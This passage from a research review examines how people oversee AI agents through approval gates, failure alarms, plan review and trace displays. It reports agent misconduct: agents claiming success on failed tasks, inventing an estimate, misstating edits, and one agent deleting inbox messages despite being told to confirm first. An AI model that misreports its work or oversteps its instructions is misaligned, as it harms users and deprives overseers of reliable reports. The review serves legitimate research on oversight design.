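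Vasta and Biondi found practically no difference in mental workload between supervising an automated car and driving manually (0.04 standard deviations, not significant). The result depended somewhat on how workload was measured. Drivers rated manual driving as clearly more demanding only when they also had a side task. Their reaction times to a signal suggested a slightly higher workload under automation, but slow reactions can also mean that a driver is bored.

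The result for gaze is clearer. With the automation on, drivers looked more at things unrelated to driving and less at the road, by 0.51 standard deviations. The effect did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and there was no sign of publication bias.

Vasta and Biondi also report that drivers did slightly more side tasks, such as texting, under automation (0.28). The effect was large in the three groups of drivers tested in simulators (0.76), where picking up a phone carries no risk, but small and not significant in the seven tested on real roads (0.11). There were also signs of publication bias. The combined data therefore do not establish that partial automation leads people to use their phones more in real traffic.

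Experience may change this. In two of the on-road studies, drivers who were used to partial automation paid more attention to side tasks when it was on. Research on complacency would predict this, though people who choose such cars may already differ from other drivers. An experimenter also rode along in most of the on-road studies, which probably made drivers more careful than they would have been alone.

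### Eyes on the road and attention to it

Guidelines from the US road safety agency treat looking away from the road for more than two seconds at a time as a sign of distraction. At 90 km/h, a car travels 50 metres in two seconds. Under automation, even a one-second glance at the dashboard can matter. If openpilot steers wrongly at its limit, the car can leave its lane in that time.

Driver-monitoring systems such as openpilot's are designed to prevent this by warning a driver who seems inattentive. A camera can detect whether her eyes have returned to the road after a warning, but it cannot directly detect whether she is thinking about what she sees.

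There is good reason to distinguish where operators look from how much attention they pay. Moving the automated task to the centre of the screen did not eliminate complacency, and some of Sarter and Woods's pilots overlooked missing symbols on a display they were looking at. An experiment on real roads by Figalová and colleagues, included in Vasta and Biondi's review, measured attention more directly. Thirty drivers heard a series of identical sounds with an occasional different one while electrodes recorded their brains' responses. The responses were weaker with partial automation on than in manual driving, which the researchers took to mean that the drivers had less attention to spare. The drivers reported the same workload in both cases. A camera that only tracked their gaze could not have detected the difference in brain responses.

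The evidence therefore supports using driver monitoring to check where people look, but it doesn't show that drivers who look at the road are paying attention to it. To find out whether monitoring keeps drivers attentive, researchers would have to stage a hazard that the automation misses and compare how many drivers respond in time with and without monitoring. The rate of warnings can't replace this test, because a driver can learn to face the road and keep a hand on the wheel while thinking about something else.

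The same applies to software that checks whether a user is following what an agent is doing. It can require her to keep the window open or move the mouse every few minutes, but she can do both without reading anything.

### People watching an agent on manipulative pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who watched a computer-use agent on web pages designed to mislead. A *dark pattern* is a design, such as a pre-ticked consent box, that steers users towards something they would not otherwise choose. The team built 16 websites modelled on well-known shops, social networks and video services, each with one dark pattern.

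It first tested six agents without supervision. The most robust, OpenAI's Operator agent, avoided the trap in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Other agents sometimes noticed a trap but still fell for it. Claude 3.7, for example, noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked but left it ticked because nothing more was needed to finish the task.

Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They did not know the study was about manipulation. The recordings showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another. Participants could pause a recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the rest of the task.

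People avoided more traps when watching the agent than when working alone. The average rate across the 16 tasks rose from 72% to 85%. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a decline in two. The declines are too small to mean much, since one of them is a difference of a single person.

The average says little about how well people supervise, because in most tasks the agent had already avoided the trap and the watcher only had to leave it alone. The five tasks in which Operator had stopped to ask are more informative. If the recordings followed the same course, the outcome there depended on the watcher:

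| Trap | Avoided it when working alone | Avoided it when watching Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Consent box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |

In these tasks, people avoided the trap 54% of the time on average when watching the agent and 33% when working alone. Almost half of the traps still succeeded when someone was watching. Each figure comes from about 11 people, so the differences between individual traps are uncertain.

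Much of the improvement came from caution. Watchers often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This counted as avoiding the trap even if they had not spotted it. Watchers in the study lost nothing by skipping a task, but a real customer who stops the agent still has to buy the product herself, so she may be less ready to intervene.

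Watching the agent led people to look at less of the page. Several participants said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then later went back to the site and realised they might be too small. When asked whether they had noticed anything manipulative, participants said no in 66% of the tasks they watched and 59% of those they did alone. The difference is small, but it goes in the opposite direction to the avoidance rates. People who avoid a trap without noticing it don't learn anything that would help them with the next one.

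Following the agent was also hard. Eight participants described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, for instance by assuming it had picked the cheapest product. Tang and colleagues argue that working out the agent's intentions left people with less attention for the page.

The agents in this study date from early 2025, and newer ones may fall for fewer tricks. The findings about the people watching them depend less on the particular agent, but some of the study's conditions encouraged those people to pay attention. The session lasted about an hour, a researcher was present on a video call, and every task contained a trap. A user whose agent has made its last fifty purchases without trouble has far less reason to look closely, and the complacency experiments suggest that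 she will turn to her other work.

Even in these sessions, people mostly accepted what the agent did until something looked odd, but when it asked them to confirm an action such as placing an order, they almost always stopped to examine it.

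## Asking the operator before acting: confirmations, plan approval and alarms

Tang and colleagues found that people tend to look closely when an agent asks them to confirm something, so a designer can call for the operator's attention at chosen moments instead of expecting it throughout. The layer can ask for consent before each action, or show a plan and ask the operator to approve all of it. Or a separate program can watch the run and raise an alarm when the run looks likely to fail.

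Consent and plan approval are *approval gates*, points at which the layer must wait for the operator before it acts. An alarm alone doesn't make the layer wait. All three take attention the operator could spend on something else, so it matters how many errors they help her catch.

### Whether the layer really waits

An agent has to ask for approval before it does anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a question asked afterwards only notifies the user and gives her no control. If a site has already charged her for a non-refundable house, answering "no" to "Shall I keep this booking?" won't get her money back.

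The gate also has to work when the model doesn't stop on its own. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway.

Osprey, the framework under the Accelerator Assistant, enforces its gates in software instead of relying on an instruction to the model. Hellert and colleagues explain that when approval is on, Osprey pauses before any side effect and saves the state of the run, so the work can continue from the same point even if the operator answers an hour later. She can also change the approval settings during a session with a short typed command, for example to make approval selective. Approval is therefore a mode, and she needs to see which setting is active.

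Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for building agents, has a weaker kind of gate. Microsoft's preview documentation says that a computer-use agent emails a reviewer or displays a card when it needs confirmation or more information. The reviewer answers a confirmation request by typing "Yes" or "No". The model's behaviour triggers these requests, so Microsoft warns that they may not appear every time a person would want a pause, and that customers should not rely on them as a fail-safe. The agent may also ask for information it shouldn't have, and Microsoft tells reviewers never to reply with passwords or card numbers. Removing all reviewers turns the feature off.

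Designers must also decide what happens if nobody answers. In Copilot Studio, the run stays paused until a deadline, then stops. Pandolfi and colleagues describe a similar rule in Lightfall, the control platform for X-ray experiments, for outside programs that try to connect. Lightfall shows the scientist the program's name and version, and rejects the request if she doesn't respond within a short time. Treating silence as refusal can stall a job, but when the operator is absent, it is safer than letting the layer act unless she objects.

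Lightfall's approval lasts for the rest of the session, though. If the scientist approves a program to read a detector, that approval also covers a motor command three hours later, provided her login permits it. The protection a gate gives therefore depends on how much each approval covers.

### What people approve

Yan compared three ways of asking for permission. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised the same simulated agent through 18 actions in an imaginary day of emails, travel and errands. The tasks required 11 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond what the user had requested. For example, the agent proposed to buy a $25 lounge pass, read private messages, and post publicly that the user was travelling.

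Participants in one group decided on every action themselves. In the second group, a language model let eight of the required actions through and referred ten actions to the participant, including all seven that had not been requested. Participants in the third group first wrote their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

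| | Asked about every action | Model screened the actions | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Even people who decided about every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Fatigue is unlikely to be the main reason, because they saw only 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes. They spent around eight seconds on each. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since 88% of this group let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the agent's unrequested attempts to spend money, delete a file, publish a post or read private data.

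The group that set its own rules blocked the least. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions themselves during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 and "allow" rules had let through 15.

The approval rate was high partly because participants who had chosen "never" for private data got no more questions about it, so the remaining prompts went to more permissive participants. But that can't explain why the group blocked fewer actions overall, because a "never" rule also counts as a block. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't isolate a cause.

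Another reason for caution is that Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group after random assignment had ended. The difference between that group and the one with the model was also no longer reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The agent touched no real accounts, and people may decide differently when their own bank statements are on the screen. Participants in all three groups reported a high degree of control, so their ratings did not show that one group was letting much more through.

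### Asking about fewer actions

An agent that works all day could ask far more than 18 times. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer series of actions. It recommends asking for human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is.

Suppose a layer sends its operator 200 requests a day, and 1% of them, or two, contain an error. If she catches 90% of the errors, an average of 0.2 a day get through. If the number of requests tires her and she catches only 30%, the average rises to 1.4.

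Now suppose the layer asks only about the 20 riskiest requests, which contain 80% of the errors, and she catches 90% of the errors in them. Those 20 requests contain 1.6 errors, of which she misses 0.16. Another 0.4 are among the 180 requests she never sees, so 0.56 errors get through.

In general,

errors that get through = E · (1 − s · d)

where E is the number of errors, s is the share of them in the requests the operator sees, and d is the share of these that she catches. Asking about everything makes s equal to 1. In the example, it does better than asking about 20 requests only if she can catch more than 72% of the errors while answering all 200. Asking selectively fails if the layer is bad at picking out the risky requests. If the 20 she sees hold only a third of the errors, 1.4 get through again, although she still catches 90% of what she sees.

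According to a post on Changkun's blog, the company Galileo aims to refer 10–15% of decisions to a person, which is close to the share of one request in ten.

The assumed detection rate of 90% is harder to defend. In Yan's study, seven of the ten prompts left after the model's screening concerned unrequested actions, and people blocked only 54% of these. People who saw all 18 prompts blocked 60%. At those rates, an operator asked about all 200 requests would let through about 0.8 errors, and one asked about only the riskiest 20 would let through 1.1. The argument for asking less therefore depends on people catching fewer errors as the number of requests grows. Research on vigilance makes that likely, but a session with 18 prompts is too short to show it.

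Yan also tested how well a language model can sort actions by their consequences. Yan gave the model the names and descriptions of tools that agents can use, and simulated a user who had forbidden one kind of action. The model failed to stop 14% of the tools that the ban covered and stopped 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model had high confidence in most of its mistakes.

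A designer can reduce the need for such sorting by making actions easier to undo. In their framework for securing computer-use agents, Chen and colleagues recommend a confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. They also recommend that agents use drafts, dry runs and the recycle bin where possible. An agent that saves an email as a draft needs to ask only before sending it.

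Changkun's post describes a study in which asking for confirmation at the points where actions became irreversible cut task time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred this to confirming everything or confirming only at the end. The post is a second-hand account, and neither figure measures how many errors people caught.

Another way to ask less often is to group related actions. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. If an agent renames a project in 20 files, the user can judge one list of changes more easily than 20 separate prompts, because a file that doesn't belong stands out. This works for changes the agent can undo or hold back, but not for payments it has already made.

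Designers may also want an agent to ask fewer questions as it proves reliable, as the Singapore Consensus recommends. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that a system can safely automate them. But a long run of approvals may also mean that the operator has stopped reading the requests. If 1% of requests contain an error, an operator who catches every error has a 37% chance of approving 100 requests in a row (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If she catches only 30% of errors, the chance is 74% (0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74). Because the careless operator is twice as likely to approve all 100, someone should check whether the approved actions were correct before removing a question.

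### Approving a plan

A plan can replace many small questions with one larger one. For the Accelerator Assistant's magnet scan, the operator approves a script instead of confirming each of the 30 positions for every magnet. Reviewing a plan also lets the user catch some misunderstandings while they are still easy to fix. If a booking agent's plan begins with a search for houses in June, the user can change the month to May before the agent opens the site.

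In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers described revising plans with their agents and suggesting solutions before the agents started, sometimes to prevent mistakes the developers knew about. They did little monitoring while the agents worked.

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent in a study with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and how closely they involved the user. The agent took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but users' success at stepping in once such an action was visible did not improve as much.

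The result makes sense because reviewing a plan helps the user correct the agent before it starts. A user who reads "choose the cheapest rate" can add "with free cancellation", and the agent then never ticks the wrong rate. But the plan can't cover a pre-ticked insurance box that the agent comes across only on the payment page. The user has to notice it during the run, just as she would without a plan. Chen, Zhang and colleagues' qualitative findings support this reading, since they suggest that intervention depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like one that required judgement, and not only on having the controls. No strategy was best on all of the participants' ratings.

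*The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society (2026), uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the underlying difficulty. An agent can go wrong when it turns the user's goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions. Approving a plan guards against the first kind of error. A user could approve the plan "book a refundable house" and still end up with a non-refundable booking because the agent mistook the rate for a refundable one.

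An agent that chooses its next step after every screenshot needs to ask the user for a second confirmation just before the payment, so she can compare the actual house, dates and conditions with what she approved.

A plan also helps only if the operator reads it. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of the software practitioners who answered a survey said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. Practitioners also tended to become less involved as their confidence in an agent grew. The figure is for reasoning rather than plans, but a plan of several pages takes similar effort to read.

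### An alarm while the agent works

Ideally, an alarm interrupts only bad runs, whereas an approval gate also interrupts good ones. The simplest alarm would be the agent's own report that it is in trouble, but Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) found in *CURA* that they could not rely on this. Their agent, based on the model Qwen3.7-Plus, attempted 361 short desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, fully solving 290 and failing 71. It ended 64 of the failed runs by claiming success, including one in which it had earlier written, "Wait, I've been going in circles." It never used the command for reporting failure.

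CURA, the team's alarm, monitors the agent from outside. At each step it takes six measurements. These include how often the agent has recently written phrases such as "not working", how much text it has produced, and how far the new screen differs from what would usually follow in a successful run. CURA expresses each measurement as a distance from its normal value and combines them into a score S, which is higher when the step looks more like part of a failing run. It then updates a running total W:

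new W = max(0, old W + S − 0.5)

CURA's alarm responds to sustained trouble rather than brief problems. It sounds when W reaches a threshold, 16.97 in the main setting. If every step scores 2.5, W rises by 2 each time and the alarm sounds at the ninth step. A single odd step scoring 5 adds only 4.5, and nine ordinary steps scoring 0 bring W back to zero.

Kumar and colleagues used only successful runs to set the alarm threshold, so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of successful runs would set off the alarm. They call such a threshold "certified", but the guarantee limits only false alarms, not missed failures, and it holds only for runs like those used to set the threshold.

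CURA detected 30 of the 71 failures (42.3%). The median warning came 31 steps before the end of the run, which would give an operator some time to act. Much of the signal comes from run length, since failed runs were 2.4 times as long as successful ones. CURA detected 41% of failures on runs the team had not used for tuning. An alarm that only counted steps detected 34% at a similar rate of false alarms.

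CURA detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several applications, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in tasks with documents or the media player. It usually missed failed runs that ended quickly and without visible trouble. It would probably also miss a booking for the wrong month, because an agent can make that booking as smoothly as a correct one. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about style, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the run from a successful one.

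Some of the risk could be measured before the agent changed anything. The agent started each task with a check in which it could read files and inspect windows but not change them. This check screened out 20 of 27 impossible tasks and no possible ones. Ranking runs by measurements from this stage, such as how long the model deliberated, also placed a failed run above a successful one in risk 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These measurements are too weak to base a decision on alone, but they might help decide which runs the operator should watch.

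### How many alarms are real

The 42.3% reported for CURA is a share of the runs that failed, while the false-alarm rate of 6.6% is a share of the runs that succeeded (19 of 290). An operator who hears the alarm wants to know how likely it is that the current run is failing, which also depends on how often the agent fails.

In the test, about one run in five failed, and 30 of the 49 alarms were real. If an agent failed in only 5% of its runs, 50 out of 1,000 runs would fail. The alarm would sound in 42.3% of those, or about 21, and in 6.6% of the 950 successful runs, or about 63. Only about 21 of the 84 alarms, or one in four, would be real.

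| Runs that fail | Real alarms per 1,000 runs | False alarms per 1,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real | Failure rate among runs without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 85 | 53 | 62% | 13% |
| 5% | 21 | 63 | 25% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 4 | 65 | 6% | 0.6% |

As the agent gets better, an alarm is less likely to indicate a real failure. At a failure rate of 5%, alarms still save work, because the operator finds one failure for every four runs she inspects after an alarm, compared with one in 20 if she picked runs at random. But after three false alarms in a row, she may stop inspecting. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a run succeeded, since it lowers the chance of failure only from 5% to 3.1%, and 29 of the 50 failures raise no alarm.

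The table assumes that CURA's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same when the agent improves. When Kumar and colleagues applied the alarm to runs with a stronger planning model, keeping the old threshold tripled the false-alarm rate. If detection had stayed at 42.3%, about one alarm in ten would be real at a failure rate of 5%. Anyone who updates the agent has to set the threshold again.

In the study, another AI model responded to the alarm, so the results don't show how people would respond. With a more sensitive threshold, each alarm prompted Claude Opus 5 to check the plan, the latest steps and the screen, then give a short correction or have the agent plan again. This turned 23 failed tasks into successes. The alarm also flagged 46 runs that had been successful, and 8 of these tasks failed under supervision. The number of solved tasks therefore rose from 290 to 305. Some of the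 gains and losses may be due to chance, since the agent doesn't behave the same way every time.

Stopping each run when the alarm sounded lowered the share of fully solved tasks from 80.3% to 72.3%, because false alarms ended runs that would have succeeded. An alarm of this quality justifies checking a run, but not ending it.

### Predicting when the user would step in

An agent could also learn when to ask from data on when people intervene. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people each complete 20 tasks on real websites with an agent they could pause, correct and restart. The 400 runs form a dataset called CowCorpus. In the ten tasks that everyone did, the agent averaged 7.1 steps and the user 1.6. In the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9.

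People often stepped in to correct a mistake, break a loop or get past a menu the agent couldn't handle. Sometimes they realised what they wanted only while watching. A participant might ask for toothpaste and think of a preferred brand only when the agent picked another. There would be no reason for CURA to sound an alarm in that case, since the agent was doing what the participant had asked.

Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups according to how often they stepped in, how much they did, how late they did it and whether they gave control back:

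- *Hands-off* users rarely stepped in at all.
- *Takeover* users stepped in seldom and late, and then usually finished the task themselves.
- *Hands-on* users stepped in often and took turns with the agent.
- *Collaborative* users stepped in earlier and briefly, and consistently handed control back.

The researchers set the number of groups at four and studied only 20 people, so other patterns may well exist. The groups still suggest that the same number of prompts would suit some users much better than others. A takeover user needs the agent to leave the page in a state she can continue from, while a collaborative user needs it to account for what she has just changed.

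The team then trained language models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. The best trained model was right 85.3% of the time, the same accuracy as always predicting "no intervention", since users intervened in only about 15% of the test steps. The team reports that training raised the models' accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points, but the gain was this large because the untrained models were very poor.

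The model's other scores imply that it correctly predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and predicted another 8 that didn't happen. If an agent had asked the user whenever the model predicted an intervention, half of its questions would have come at steps where the user did intervene, compared with about one in seven for an agent that asks at every step. The model had therefore learnt something, but the agent would not have asked at the other 29 steps where users intervened.

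Guo and colleagues also built the prediction into a working agent that asked users only when it predicted they would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier version, though only four of them had used both. The questions covered effort, speed and the sense of control, among other things, so the ratings don't establish whether users caught more errors.

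A model trained on past interventions can learn only from problems that somebody noticed. If users regularly overlook a pre-ticked insurance box, the training data labels those steps as needing no intervention, and the agent learns to continue without asking. The user can then discover the insurance only by checking the finished booking.

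## Checking finished work from logs, summaries and results

A user checking a finished booking for an unwanted insurance charge can look at the result, such as a confirmation page with the dates and the price, and at the *trace*, the record of plans, actions, reasons and screenshots that the agent shows her. She compares the result with her request, searches the trace if something looks odd, and then accepts the booking, corrects it or tells the agent to try again.

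The operator can check finished work at her own pace, which is easier than following a pointer across the screen. But by then the agent may already have made a payment, and much of the trace is the agent's own account of its work.

### What a closing message is worth

The quickest check is to read the agent's completion message, but Kumar and colleagues' agent sent one in most of its failed runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes the same pattern as *false success*, in which the agent reports completion but the state of the system shows otherwise. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps where a program can inspect the database afterwards, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled completion.

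Web agents can also report a task as finished when they have only stopped working on it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers put obstacles in an agent's way. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared at least 99% of these runs finished, but between 54% and 85% of those had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to a shop, received a forged confirmation and stopped without checking the order's status. The obstacles make failure much more common than in ordinary use, so these percentages are a poor guide to everyday error rates.

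Of the user reports of failures collected in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 679 (10.3%) concerned agents that misrepresented their own actions. One user found that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but left one unchanged. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores false completion claims in its documentation for the Claude 5 models and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subordinate agents' claims without verifying them.

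To check a summary, the user therefore has to go back to what the agent did, as *HANSEL* (2026) points out. Asking another AI model to do this may not help much. On AppWorld, the best automated judge in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* would rank a successful run above a failed one only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The judges tended to take long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success.

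### Errors people missed in an ordinary trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people find errors in a trace. The studies used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent whose trace consists of a plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

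In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might while using the agent alongside other work. They could edit its plans and take over the browser. Even so, one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers.

The hardest task was working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if it visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and made up an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at that moment.

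These errors were small and easy to miss in a long trace. Participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

Reading a log carefully does not help if the log is wrong. The participant whose pizza order failed had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Checking the cart would have revealed the error.

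Some gaps in the result were not failures of oversight. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that good enough. Others changed what they wanted once they saw the options, so their original request was no longer the right standard for judging the result.

### Three ways to shorten the trace

The second study tested three shorter displays. The *Flowchart* showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes. The *Citation* display gave the answer in prose, with each claim linked to a screenshot. The *Specification* listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each with a ticked or empty box. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family with a museum membership would not bring guests.

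Participants judged finished answers to factual questions. For each display, two answers were wrong and one was right. On some tasks, the team also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

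Participants who accepted wrong answers with the Flowchart often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can visit the right websites in the right order and still copy the wrong price. With the Specification, participants had to consider whether the answer met each requirement, and they could see what the agent had been unable to find.

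Each display had its own three questions, which weakens the comparison. The errors in the Specification may have been easier to find, and people also spent longer on it. They went back to the full trace eight times with the Specification, four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation display. Some found the list of requirements hard to connect with what the agent had done.

### A faster display that found no more errors

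For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the Specification with the full trace. Participants could click a requirement to go to the relevant line of text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. For example, the agent calculated that a group would save $195 with annual passes to a Philadelphia museum, when the correct figure was $265. Participants had about five minutes per question and could use the web freely.

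The team reported the differences as *effect sizes*, which express a difference in units of the usual variation between results. This makes it possible to compare measures as different as seconds and confidence ratings. The measure they used, Hedges' g, is

g = J · (average with the new display − average with the ordinary trace) / s

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary, and J is a small correction for small samples. When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 229.6 seconds with the new display and 270.8 with the ordinary trace. The standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds and J was about 0.97, so

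g = 0.97 · (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

The minus sign means people were faster with the new display. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when the participant found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
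| Confidence when the participant missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The new display did not help people find more errors. The published averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new display because people accepted two right answers that they had rejected with the ordinary trace.

However, when people missed an error, they were more confident with the new display, perhaps partly because of its green ticks. The researchers had prepared the display by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the trace wrongly recorded it as met. Participants then saw the agent's mistake repeated in what looked like an independent check.

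All of these results are uncertain because the study was small. A *95% confidence interval* gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for time saved runs from a very large improvement to a slight loss, so the study doesn't establish that the new display is faster. The interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes zero. It was also calculated as if each judgement came from a different person, although the same 12 people made all of them, so the true uncertainty may be greater. The measured effect on accuracy was small, but its interval extends to 0.94, so a useful improvement is still possible.

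The setting may also have hidden a difference between the displays. Many participants did the task themselves using the web, which works equally well with either display. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

Neither display could fully help users notice what the agent had failed to do. For one question, the agent answered that no film met the criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did. Even when a trace lists every page the agent opened, the user still has to think of the page it should have opened. One participant described the difficulty this way: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

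### Code that looks fine

A code reviewer has a better tool, because she can run the code and see what it does. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use it. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks. They could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. They had to pass an automatic check before submitting each task.

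The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it contained a fault that caused it to fail the automatic check. In the remaining two, the researchers had placed a *silent defect*, a fault that the check did not catch. According to the instructions, the check covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the team had a result. The rate varied widely by defect. In one task, the program had to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged a class that ended at ten o'clock with one that began at ten. One participant in 12 fixed this, while nine in 12 fixed a fault in a billing program.

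### Where checking broke down

The billing program had to calculate how much each gym member owed. It should have added approved charges, subtracted refunds and ignored cancelled charges. The defective version ignored refunds as well. Suppose a participant tries these inputs:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the defective program | Does it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 | No |
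| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 | No |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 | Yes |

The test with the cancelled charge is sensible because it covers one of the requirements, but it can't reveal this fault. To find and fix the fault through testing, the participant has to think of refunds, notice that $50 is wrong, correct the program and test again. She could also spot the fault by reading the code.

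Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect across all the tasks:

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
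| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did some checking of their own in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness does not explain most of the failures. The more common problem was that their checks could not have revealed the fault. Some asked the agent to check its own code or write the tests, which can help only if the participant understands what the tests cover. An agent that misread the rule on refunds may well repeat the mistake in its tests.

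After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks addressed a specific requirement, and participants were better at recognising a fault when they saw one. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

### Confidence as a sign of oversight

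After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which a silent defect remained. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, and it barely changed after they saw their results from the first half.

A final question such as "Are you sure this is correct?" would therefore have stopped few of these errors. People who approve faulty work usually believe it is fine, as the study's title suggests. In George and colleagues' study, drivers' ratings of control were also a poor guide to how well they reacted.

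Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more informative. Participants rated their checking at 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed the silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The rating was mainly useful for comparing tasks done by the same person, since people use such scales differently. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so making everyone wait five more minutes might achieve little.

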